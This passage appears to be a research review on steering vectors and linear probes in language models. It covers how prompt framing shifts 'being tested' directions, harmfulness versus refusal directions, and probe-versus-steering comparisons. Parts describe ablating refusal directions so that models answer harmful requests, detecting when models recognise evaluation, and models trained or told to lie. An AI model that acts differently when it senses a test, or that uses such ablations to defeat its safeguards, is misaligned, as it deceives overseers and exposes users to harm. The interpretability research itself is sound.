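A 2024 forum post, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, gives a much better example of different vectors with the same effect. It starts with a vector that makes Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer requests in Python, even ones it would otherwise refuse. The author then searched for other vectors that had a similar effect on activations eight layers later, requiring each to be perpendicular to all the previous ones. More than 800 made the model write code, and most of these gave next-word probabilities very close to the original vector's.

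But the null-space argument doesn't explain these vectors well. If they all had the same Jv, their average would have it too, because J is linear. Yet the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal and no code. *The result of averaging the first 20 generated orthogonal vectors*, a comment on the post, points out that averaging n perpendicular vectors makes the result √n times shorter. Each vector had a length of about 20, so their average had a length of about 4.5. Under the null-space argument, this shouldn't matter, because averaging would cancel only the parts that have no effect.

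The vectors must therefore depend on the model's non-linear response to large pushes, which the proof leaves out. The original vector had a length of only 7, and the new vectors that the author shortened to that length stopped working. The author considers the possibility that the full-length vectors push activations outside their normal range. If so, many directions can produce the behaviour but may reveal little about how the model normally comes to write code.

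### Many equivalent vectors or several mechanisms?

The claim that behaviour leaves the direction undetermined is different from the claim that a model has several refusal mechanisms. The earlier hypothetical model, which refuses according to the sum of two coordinates, has one mechanism, yet adding any multiple of (1, −1) to a steering vector does not change the vector's effect. A model could also have two separate refusal mechanisms and no null space.

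Vectors with different effects can look equivalent when researchers record only broad features of behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for five traits, including autonomy and deference, mostly shifted one general tendency towards independent action in a model with 35 billion parameters, although no two of the vectors had a cosine above 0.086. Recording only whether a model refuses can likewise hide large differences in how vectors affect its answers.

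Showing that vectors work separately is harder than showing that they point in different directions. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), two families of steering vectors kept about 92% of their effect on behaviour after the researchers removed the part of each that overlapped with the other. This suggests that the families work through separate components, but the two equivalent vectors in the toy model would pass the same test. In that model, removing the component of (−1, −2, 3) along v leaves a vector with 1.8 times the original effect.

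The same researchers ran a more informative test by interfering with a suspected common route. They removed twelve directions associated with shortcuts in how the models answer questions about themselves. Steering then had almost no effect on those answers, but it kept 99% of its effect when they removed twelve random directions instead. The different vectors for self-reports therefore seem to rely on some of the same components.

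### Assumptions that could make the direction unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath think further assumptions could make the direction unique. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, the workshop version of their paper, mentions statistical independence and sparsity, and the longer paper adds invariance across settings. Independence would favour directions whose scores vary independently, so it would rule out a direction that mixed formality with topic if the two were unrelated. Sparsity would favour descriptions of each activation that use only a few directions, and invariance would favour directions that keep the same relationship to the concept across topics and genres. Venkatesh and Kurapath haven't tested whether any of these assumptions is enough. A direction chosen this way would be canonical only if the model satisfied the assumption.

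One could also choose the shortest of the equivalent vectors, which has no component in the null space. In the toy model this is (1, 0, 1), and it steers exactly as v does. But which vector is shortest depends on the inner product, and may also vary between prompts if the null space does.

Researchers who compute a mean difference avoid this ambiguity because they calculate the vector from activations instead of inferring it from the model's outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath allow the researcher to observe activations at one layer, but their formula for equivalence compares only outputs. Once a researcher has chosen the texts, layer and token position, the activations determine exactly one mean difference v, even if v + v₀ would steer the model the same way. Whether v is unique in a broader sense depends on how much it changes with those choices.

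## How far token position, pooling and choice of prompts move the direction

Some choices made in computing a mean difference barely change its direction, while others produce nearly perpendicular directions for what is supposedly the same concept. The table orders several choices by the cosine between the directions obtained by varying each one. The order is rough because the figures come from different concepts and models.

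| What differs between the two directions | Concept and models | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Task texts, with the same framing | Being tested, ten models | 0.9995 |
| Padded batches or one prompt at a time | Refusal, Qwen 1.8B | Above 0.95 at most layers |
| Topics, reading the last token | English sentiment, four models | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| Subtracting the base model's activations or not | Refusal, three models | 0.50 to 0.86 |
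| Topics, averaging over tokens | English sentiment, four models | 0.46 to 0.79 |
| Prompt template | Various behaviours, Llama-2 7B | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Wording that announces a test or ordinary use | Being tested, ten models | 0.37 |
| Last token of the request or of the chat template | Harmfulness and refusal, Llama-2 7B | About 0.1 |

### Choices that barely matter

Noël's experiment separates the effect of resampling prompts from the effect of rewording them. The concept is whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote six introductions that announce an evaluation, such as a notice that human supervisors are watching the session, and six that describe ordinary use, such as a private chat with a member of the public. Pairing each evaluation introduction with each ordinary one gives 36 contrast sets. They all use the same task texts, so the two groups of prompts in a set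 differ only in their introductions. Noël ran the prompts through ten chat models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens.

Directions computed from two separate halves of the task texts, with the same pair of introductions, had a cosine of 0.9995 with each other. Even a single task text gave a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the one from the full set. Every task text appears with both introductions, so most of its contribution cancels in the subtraction.

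Archit Manek published another contrast set for the same concept, in which the wording varies from item to item. The direction from a single item had a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set, although the directions from two halves of the set still had a cosine of 0.931. The number of prompts a researcher needs therefore depends on how closely the two groups of prompts being contrasted match.

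Batching also has little effect on the direction. Software that runs several prompts at once fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, which can slightly change the activations. In Qwen 1.8B, refusal directions from padded batches and from single prompts had cosine similarities above 0.95 at nearly every layer, with a small dip around layers 7 to 10.

### Thirty-six framings of one concept

In Noël's experiment, the average cosine between directions drops from 0.9995 to 0.37, an angle of about 68°, when the introductions differ. All 36 framings share 27.3% of the variance in the directions, while 39.9% is specific to the evaluation introduction and 31.5% to the deployment introduction.

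The arithmetic of the mean difference explains this split. Let μₑ be the average activation with evaluation introduction e, and ν_d the average with deployment introduction d. Before normalisation, the direction is

μₑ − ν_d = (μ̄ − ν̄) + (μₑ − μ̄) − (ν_d − ν̄)

where the bars mark averages over all six introductions of a kind. The term μ̄ − ν̄ is the same for every framing. The other two terms contain whatever is peculiar to one introduction, such as supervisors or private chats, and they make up most of the result.

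The 0.37 figure is an average over all pairs of framings, including those with one introduction in common. Noël's shares imply that the cosine between two directions with no introduction in common should be lower, about 0.27.

Adding more introductions can fix this, but adding more task texts can't. If the parts peculiar to each introduction are independent, averaging over k introductions of each kind divides their variance by k. With one of each, Noël's shares give an expected cosine of about 0.53 between the resulting direction and the common part. The cosine rises to 0.83 with six of each and 0.95 with about 24. The common part may still not be the concept. If every evaluation notice is more formal than every description of ordinary use, averaging will preserve that difference in formality.

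The direction still depended on the framing when Noël read only the last token, so averaging over the many tokens in long introductions cannot be the only cause. The cosine was 0.35 between framings and still 0.98 between halves with the same framing.

Noël varied the framing only for test recognition, so the 0.37 may not apply to refusal. There is some evidence of the same problem for other behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on Llama-2 7B, put the same data into different prompt templates and got steering vectors with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors had similar steering effects, so testing behaviour alone wouldn't have shown how much they differed.

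*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example closer to refusal, though it studied how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions it can't answer rather than harmful requests. The mean difference reflected the questions' topics and whether they concerned current matters, while a trained probe reflected the wording of the refusal. The ten top-ranked tokens for the probe's direction were all versions of "as", the most common opening of these refusals. If unanswerable questions tend to be about recent events, using a larger sample of them won't remove that tendency.

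### How the wording changes published results

Researchers have used directions for test recognition to study whether larger models are better at noticing tests. They score each model by how far the direction's AUROC is from 0.5, at the layer where this distance is largest. Two published studies found opposite trends with model size.

Noël reproduced both the rise and the fall in score with model size in four Qwen2.5 models by changing only the prompts. When the evaluation introduction was the notice about human supervisors, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 if the other introduction described an agent in the middle of a job, −0.02 if it described a model serving an application, and −0.82 if it described a private chat. Across all 36 framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

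Each framing has its own fairly stable trend. When Noël recalculated the trends on separate halves of the scoring texts, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78. This check matters because a correlation over four models is normally weak evidence. The sign of the trend also depended on the framing in two other model families, one with six sizes and one with four.

Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. The score's reliability for ranking models, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.018 with a single framing. Using unlimited scoring texts would raise it to 0.021, while using unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

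Unreported implementation details affected the score more than the choice of model did. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline, all consistent with the published description, and the choice between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score. At one point, a different line-ending convention in a prompt file changed the tokens and reversed the sign of a main result. Some implementation choices, such as which layers to include in the search for the maximum, change the score without moving any direction, so these shares of variance don't measure how far the direction moves.

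A high score may not require a meaningful direction either. As a control, Noël took Manek's contrast set and randomly chose which member of each pair counted as the positive example, which removes any consistent information about being tested. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores in eight comparisons (four models, two prompt formats each).

This is possible because the scoring texts differ in obvious ways. The "test" examples are multiple-choice questions, while the "deployment" examples are real user requests, and a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. Even a random direction captures part of such a large difference. If δ is the mean difference between the scoring groups and Σ their within-class covariance, a random unit vector in d dimensions has an expected squared gap of ‖δ‖²/d and an expected variance of tr(Σ)/d,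 where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. The d cancels, so the ratio J from the Fisher discriminant is roughly

J ≈ ‖δ‖² / tr(Σ)

For Noël's data, this predicts an average AUROC of 0.57 at a single layer, and the observed value was 0.60. Taking the best of several dozen layers raises the AUROC further.

Noël ran a similar control on the harmful and harmless requests that Arditi and colleagues used. Word counts also separated these with an AUROC of 0.993, and length alone gave 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the test-recognition texts. Across both concepts, the real direction beat the control by more than two standard deviations in only 3 of 11 comparisons. For refusal, the real direction's AUROC was already close to 1, so it had little room to beat the control. The result therefore doesn't show that these directions fail to represent refusal, but near-perfect separation of these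 prompts is poor evidence that they do. Steering and ablation are better evidence because they don't depend on how easy the prompts are to tell apart.

### Sampling error or a different target?

Two directions can differ because each comes from a limited sample, or because they would differ even with unlimited data. *Split-half agreement* measures the effect of the limited sample. The researcher splits the texts in half, computes a direction from each half, and takes the cosine between the two directions.

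In thousands of dimensions, the sampling errors of the two halves are usually almost perpendicular to each other and to the underlying mean difference. If S is the squared length of that underlying difference and E the squared length of each half's error, the agreement is about

r ≈ S / (S + E)

With k times as much data, E shrinks to E/k, and the agreement becomes kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* measured this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. The researchers collected 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in each language, four on each of 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer, then repeatedly split the other 15 topics between two halves. The table gives the range of agreement over four models, or three where no layer of the fourth met the criteria.

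| Language | Tokens used | Mean difference | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Last | 0.74 to 0.88 | 0.40 to 0.68 |
| English | Average of all | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.37 |
| Hausa | Last | 0.59 to 0.76 | 0.15 to 0.33 |
| Hausa | Average of all | 0.40 to 0.61 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Yoruba | Last | 0.11 to 0.43 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Yoruba | Average of all | 0.21 to 0.32 | −0.04 to 0.16 |

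Mean differences were more stable than probe weights in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They were more stable when taken at the last token than when averaged over tokens in every model for English and Hausa, but results for Yoruba were mixed. Averaging, which is meant to reduce noise, may have mixed a clear signal at the end of the message with tokens that carry little sentiment.

Some languages would need far more data than others to reach the same agreement. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, the last-token agreement was 0.852 for English, and by the formula, reaching 0.9 would take about 12 topics in each half instead of seven or eight. For Yoruba it was 0.101, and reaching 0.9 would take about 600. A probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of the Yoruba messages correctly, which is better than chance, so a concept can be readable even when the data hardly determine its direction.

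The near-zero cosine between the English and Bashkir refusal directions could mean that the model represents refusal differently in Bashkir, or that the Bashkir direction is mostly noise. A split-half check in each language would help distinguish these explanations.

A direction can have high split-half agreement and still represent the wrong concept. In AfroLlama, one of the four models, averaging over tokens gave a Yoruba "sentiment" direction at layer 2 with a split-half agreement of 0.943, but its cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997. One possible reason is that the special token at the start of a text often has an unusually large activation. Its weight in an average over n tokens is 1/n, so the average varies with sentence length. More data would only have made the measurement of length more precise. The researchers therefore excluded every layer where the cosine with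 the length direction was 0.15 or more.

Split-half agreement also helps to show whether two contrast sets have different targets. If two directions are noisy estimates of the same one, and their split-half agreements are r₁ and r₂, the expected cosine between them is

√(g(r₁) · g(r₂)), where g(r) = 2r / (1 + r)

The function g corrects for each half containing only half the data. In one Gemma model, directions from Hausa messages by native writers and from machine translations of English had an expected cosine of 0.82 but an observed cosine of 0.58. The observed cosine was lower than expected in 14 of the 15 comparisons between native and machine-translated text, and the confidence interval for the shortfall excluded zero in seven. Machine translation therefore seems to change the target somewhat, although the formula assumes independent errors, which may not hold because the two sets cover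 the same topics.

The same formula gives an expected cosine above 0.999 for Noël's framings. The observed average was 0.37, so sampling error explains almost none of the gap.

### Subtracting the base model

Safety training adds most of a chat model's tendency to refuse, so the difference between the chat model and its base model might contain a refusal direction. Nakamura looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each of 200 harmful requests, Nakamura subtracted the base model's last-token activation from the chat model's, then took the single direction that accounts for most of these differences. The table gives this direction's absolute cosine, averaged over layers, with the standard refusal direction, which is the difference between the chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

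| Method | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template for the chat model only | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Chat template for both models | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Template for both, minus the average shift on harmless prompts | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Matching the templates greatly reduced the number of dimensions the difference seemed to span, but it barely affected the direction. Chat training shifts the activations for every prompt, and this shared shift hides the part specific to harmful requests. Suppose training moves the activations for all prompts by (10, 0) and those for harmful prompts by a further (0, 3). The total shift for harmful prompts is (10, 3), whose cosine with (0, 3) is only 0.29. Subtracting the shift for harmless prompts leaves (0, 3). Economists call this method *difference-in-differences* and use it to compare the change in a treated group with the change in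 an untreated one.

The cosines in the last row are less independent than they look. The average of Nakamura's corrected differences is

(μ₁ − μ₀ in the chat model) − (μ₁ − μ₀ in the base model)

with μ₁ for harmful prompts and μ₀ for harmless ones. The chat model's μ₁ − μ₀ is the standard refusal direction before normalisation, so the method partly recovers something it started with. The more interesting result is how far the cosines fall short of 1. A base model also distinguishes requests about weapons from factual questions, if only by topic, and the standard direction includes whatever part of that distinction survives training. The low value for Qwen could mean that this part is large, or that the differences vary so much between prompts that no single direction summarises them well.

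### The end of the request and the end of the template

Once a chat model has read the last token of a request, it has everything it needs to judge whether the request is harmful. Information about its coming response tends to collect at the template tokens that follow. A direction extracted at the end of the request might therefore represent harmfulness, while one extracted at the end of the template might represent refusal.

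In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B refused fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were missing. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Part of the computation that produces refusal evidently happens at these tokens.

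Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues instead used harmful requests that the models had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for these misjudged requests were on average closer to those for other requests with the same harmfulness. At the last template token, they were closer to those for other requests that had received the same response.

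The separation is clear in Llama-2 but much less so in Llama-3 and Qwen2, a difference the averages don't show. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that classifies each request by the model's activations at the end of the request. It recognised 94% of the harmful requests that Llama-2 had accepted, but only 59% for Llama-3 and 55% for Qwen2. The lower rates may be because some of the requests those two models accepted were borderline and the models didn't treat them as harmful.

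The harmfulness direction was the mean difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. The refusal direction was the mean difference between refused and accepted requests, measured at the end of the template. In Llama-2, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1. By comparison, the activations of new requests that the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction.

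A low cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions might only mean that the model stores the same information along different directions at different tokens. In an ordinary steering test, adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction, added at its best layer, led the model to refuse 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

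To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so judging a request harmful now meant giving the more agreeable answer. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. This is strong evidence that the two positions give directions for different concepts, because the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of harm, while the refusal direction mostly affected whether it answered negatively.

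At least in the Llama-3.1 models, the template tokens seem to carry harmfulness as well. When Siu and colleagues told models to refuse everything, the two groups of prompts differed only in harmfulness, yet directions from the template tokens still worked in the Llama-3.1 models.

The choice of template token also matters. In Llama-3.1 70B, Siu and colleagues found that candidate directions from the last token scored highly in late layers where those from the other four positions did not. They attribute this to the last token's closeness to the answer, which lets an edit affect the first output token without changing how the model processed the request. Their selection rule therefore discards last-token directions from layers beyond the typical peak for the other positions. Arditi and colleagues' rule also chose different positions in different models, so "the refusal direction" in their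 paper doesn't always come from the same position.

### Refusal after a chain of thought

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought between the end of the template and its answer, so it can decide to refuse much later than an ordinary chat model. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied this in four open models. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain, then scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

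Fixing the chain of thought made two models' answers more consistent. The average standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.21 to 0.11 in a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. This wouldn't have happened if the models had already decided by the end of the prompt. Some of the decision therefore takes place in the chain of thought, and activations from the end of the prompt can't fully capture it.

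Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted one direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the average over the whole chain of thought. The cosine similarities between the two were generally low. The chain-of-thought direction also worked best four to eight layers deeper than the template-token direction.

Neither direction consistently had the larger effect on refusal. Both were tested on 24 requests that all four models normally refuse. In the Llama model, ablating the chain-of-thought direction produced an average compliance score three times as high as ablating the end-of-prompt direction. In the other three models, ablating the end-of-prompt direction had a slightly larger effect. It also disrupted GPT-OSS-20B much more, leaving 40% of the model's chains of thought unfinished, compared with 4% when the chain-of-thought direction was ablated.

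The low cosines between the two directions could reflect the change of token position, the new contrast set or the wording of the chains of thought. For the end-of-prompt direction, the researchers contrasted prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered. For the other, they contrasted individual chains of thought by the answers that followed, so the same prompt could appear in both groups. A chain that leads to a refusal also often discusses rules and consequences, and an average over all its tokens will include that vocabulary.

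## Whether the best probe is also the direction that acts

A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks*, in which a probe must learn arbitrary labels. If a probe does well on these, its accuracy on a real concept may come more from the probe than from the network. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing*, which removes the information a probe has found and then measures how the model behaves without it. They found that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily track how much the information matters for the task, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decodability is Not Causality*.

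Even when a model uses a concept, the direction that best detects it may not be the one that best steers the model. Marks and Tegmark compared only two directions for truth, whereas Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole range between a covariance-corrected probe and the mean difference.

### Comparing directions fairly

The experiments used chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with 14 directions for each model and concept. These were the mean difference and 13 regularised versions of the Fisher discriminant, with the regularisation strength λ ranging from 0.001 to 1,000 times the average within-group variance. Each direction was used both as a probe and to steer the model.

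For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The steering effect was the shift in the odds between eight positive words, such as "great", and eight negative ones, such as "terrible".

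Pushing harder usually has a larger effect, so a comparison of directions needs some rule for how hard to push. Pushes of equal length aren't a fair test, because a model reacts more strongly to some directions than to others, whatever the concept. A direction could then win simply by disturbing the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured a side effect, K, on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

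K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_T)

Here p₀ and p_T are the model's next-word probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. All directions were compared at strengths that gave the same small K.

Suppose push A raises the sentiment score by 2 with a side effect of 0.004, while push B raises it by 1.5 with a side effect of 0.001. For small pushes, the effect grows in proportion to the strength of the push, and the side effect grows with the square of the strength. At half strength, A has the same side effect as B but raises the score by only 1, so B is the better direction.

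This rule equalises the disturbance only on neutral text, so two directions with the same K could still disturb restaurant reviews by different amounts. The choice of K seems to matter little. When Sadeghi and Becker varied K from a quarter to four times its original value, the best steering direction always had a λ of at least three times the average variance.

### Where probing and steering peak

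In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had a λ between one and three times the average variance and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was a worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference.

The loss from steering with a probe instead of the mean difference depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average variance had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction in the range clearly beat the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (99% to 111% of its effect). An intermediate direction, which Sadeghi and Becker chose using half of the held-out reviews, did better than both. On the other half, its effect was 27% to 56% larger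 than the mean difference's.

Most of this pattern follows from simple geometry. If behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference Δμ, then at a fixed side effect

effect of w_λ / effect of Δμ ≈ (a_λ / a_Δμ) · cos(w_λ, Δμ)

where a_λ and a_Δμ are the strengths at which the two directions reach the allowed K. Near the best probe, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on K allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference. A cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong would give 42% of the mean difference's effect. Across the 14 directions, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. But they were too low for the intermediate sentiment directions in Llama and Qwen, so something perpendicular to the mean difference also steers sentiment there.

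The advantage of the intermediate directions may come partly from a mismatch between the texts used for extraction and those used for steering. The sentiment directions came from up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts had 24 words and a closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with the same kind of text for both. The table gives steering effects relative to the mean difference, first with the original texts and then with matched ones.

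| Concept | Model | λ = average variance, original / matched | Direction chosen on other data, original / matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

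With matched texts, the gain for sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The ratios for truthfulness in Gemma are large because matching the texts meant dropping an instruction from the prompt, which cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19 and made every other direction look better by comparison.

In all six combinations, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, but the gap can be small. With matched texts, the best sentiment probe in Llama had a λ of 32 times the average variance, so the 0.22 in the table understates how well the best probe steers.

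### The same comparison at other layers

Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using six directions. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 55 of these, the best directions for steering didn't overlap with the best ones for probing, even after allowing for sampling error. The one exception among the 60 was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference barely steered. The result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of layer, but the combinations aren't independent tests, since they come from three models and two concepts and neighbouring layers behave alike.

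Between layers 14 and 28 of Llama, the best truthfulness probe's AUROC fell only from 0.960 to 0.937, while the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.333 to 0.011. Truth is still easy to read at layer 28, but steering it there hardly affects the answer, perhaps because the model has already done most of the relevant computation. A researcher who picks a layer by probe accuracy could therefore choose one where steering does almost nothing. For sentiment, by contrast, the steering effect rose from 0.849 to 1.135 between the same layers.

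These results are for regularised discriminants, and a logistic regression probe could behave somewhat differently. Sadeghi and Becker also measured shifts in probability, which don't always change a model's answer.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter?

A probe direction can combine features the model uses with others it doesn't. Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate the two with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to give wrong "True" or "False" answers to factual questions, and used an SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 20.

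One ranking of the latents used the size of the dot product between each latent's direction and the truth probe. The other used the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in a latent would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 latents in each ranking had 12 in common, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200. Random lists of 100 would share fewer than one on average.

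Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only latents narrowed. The shared latents then flipped 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only ones 8.5%.

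Another comparison suggests that the model does not ignore most of the probe. The table gives the average share of answers flipped over five runs, with 16 latents in each set.

| What the researchers ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Latents that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Latents high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
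| Latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random latents | 0.8% |

Ablating the whole direction had more effect than ablating the 16 shared latents, so this probe direction does affect the model. It comes from regressing activations on the truth labels, with an adjustment for negated statements, which makes it a pattern much like the mean difference rather than a covariance-corrected probe. Its effect is therefore consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's results.

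The ranking by alignment is flawed because it ignores whether a latent is ever active. A latent that is nearly always zero contributes almost nothing, however closely it points along the probe. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, 16 latents had almost the same effect as the whole direction, and only three of them were among the 16 most aligned. The gradient ranking did no better than alignment. The 12% overlap is therefore between two lists that each predict the effect of ablation poorly, and we can't use it to infer what share of the probe the model uses.

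It's also unclear whether the shared latents represent truth. In a test with 800 statements, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so most answers could only flip to "False". Even so, 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones, which would also happen if the latents simply favoured the word "True".

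When Tiwari and colleagues varied the regularisation of a logistic-regression probe, its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 latents with the largest weights changed almost completely. The lists from the strongest setting and the unregularised probe had a Jaccard overlap (shared latents divided by all latents in either list) of only 0.07. Which latents such a probe weights most heavily therefore depends partly on a setting that hardly affects its training accuracy.

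### Concepts that are easier to read than to change

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a more extreme gap between how well a probe reads a concept and how well it steers the model. In its game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a model earns rewards for telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival. In a trained Gemma-2-9B that lied to every rival, a probe fitted on conversations with allies and rivals read the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the steering vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation.

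Another version of Gemma-2-9B lied because it was instructed to. In that model, Jayabahu compared the same kind of probe with one fitted only on conversations with allies. The allies-only probe read the bit less accurately, but pushing along its direction at layer 32 had a larger effect. When the bit was 1, the rate of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 16% to 93% across the strengths tested, compared with 37% to 52% for the other probe.

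The comparison is complicated because, with allies, the true bit is always the answer the model should give, so the ally-only probe may have learned the answer instead of the truth. If it did, we would expect pushing along it to change the model's answer. Steering also did not fail in every trained model. In a trained Qwen2.5-14B, pushing along the accurate probe by 2.18 times the length of a typical activation raised the truthful rate to 57%.

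Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes on medical exam questions, targeting those on questions the model answered correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts. A probe distinguished these mistakes from other mistakes with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 points above the 66.7% from always guessing the larger group. A second probe distinguished them from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

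Liu tested 29 ways of steering a model towards correct answers on 1,273 questions and found no reliable improvement. The methods included mean differences, probe weights, steering several layers at once and directions taken from the end of the prompt. Steering with the more accurate probe raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, well within chance, and steering more strongly lowered it by 3.8 points. Steering refusal did work in a separate test, so a bug in the code probably doesn't explain the null results.

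Each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a real change of 2.5 points. Liu argues that 29 near-zero results together make such a change very unlikely. If the tests were independent, all 29 would miss a real change of that size about once in 650 tries. But they reused the same questions and many of the same activations, so a small benefit from one of the methods remains possible.

The model seems to use something along the direction for these mistakes. Removing that direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions changed it by 0.3 on average. Liu suggests that the signal for the mistakes overlaps with what the model needs to answer correctly. A small non-linear network trained to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong, so a fixed direction may be too imprecise to correct these mistakes.

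Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, searched much more widely in a much smaller model, with 3 million parameters. They trained it on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. By the end of the model's working, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. They steered with probe weights, mean differences and vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely, and varied the position, the strength and the part of the network they steered. In the attention-head tests, no setting fixed more than 5 of 256 problems, and the settings that fixed 5 broke 3 or 4 others.

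In these two studies, both the probe and the mean difference failed when used to steer the model, so the studies don't show that the probe is worse for steering. The failures may have more to do with correctness than with probes. Pushing a model in one direction can make it more inclined to refuse or to write a positive review, but the same push can't supply the right sum for every problem. In the arithmetic task, the probe was also most accurate near the end, when little of the working remained to change.

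In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic-regression probe to correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers, and steering along it shifted Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate by 9.1 percentage points. Like Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment results, this shows that a trained probe can be useful for steering, but not that it's the best direction available.

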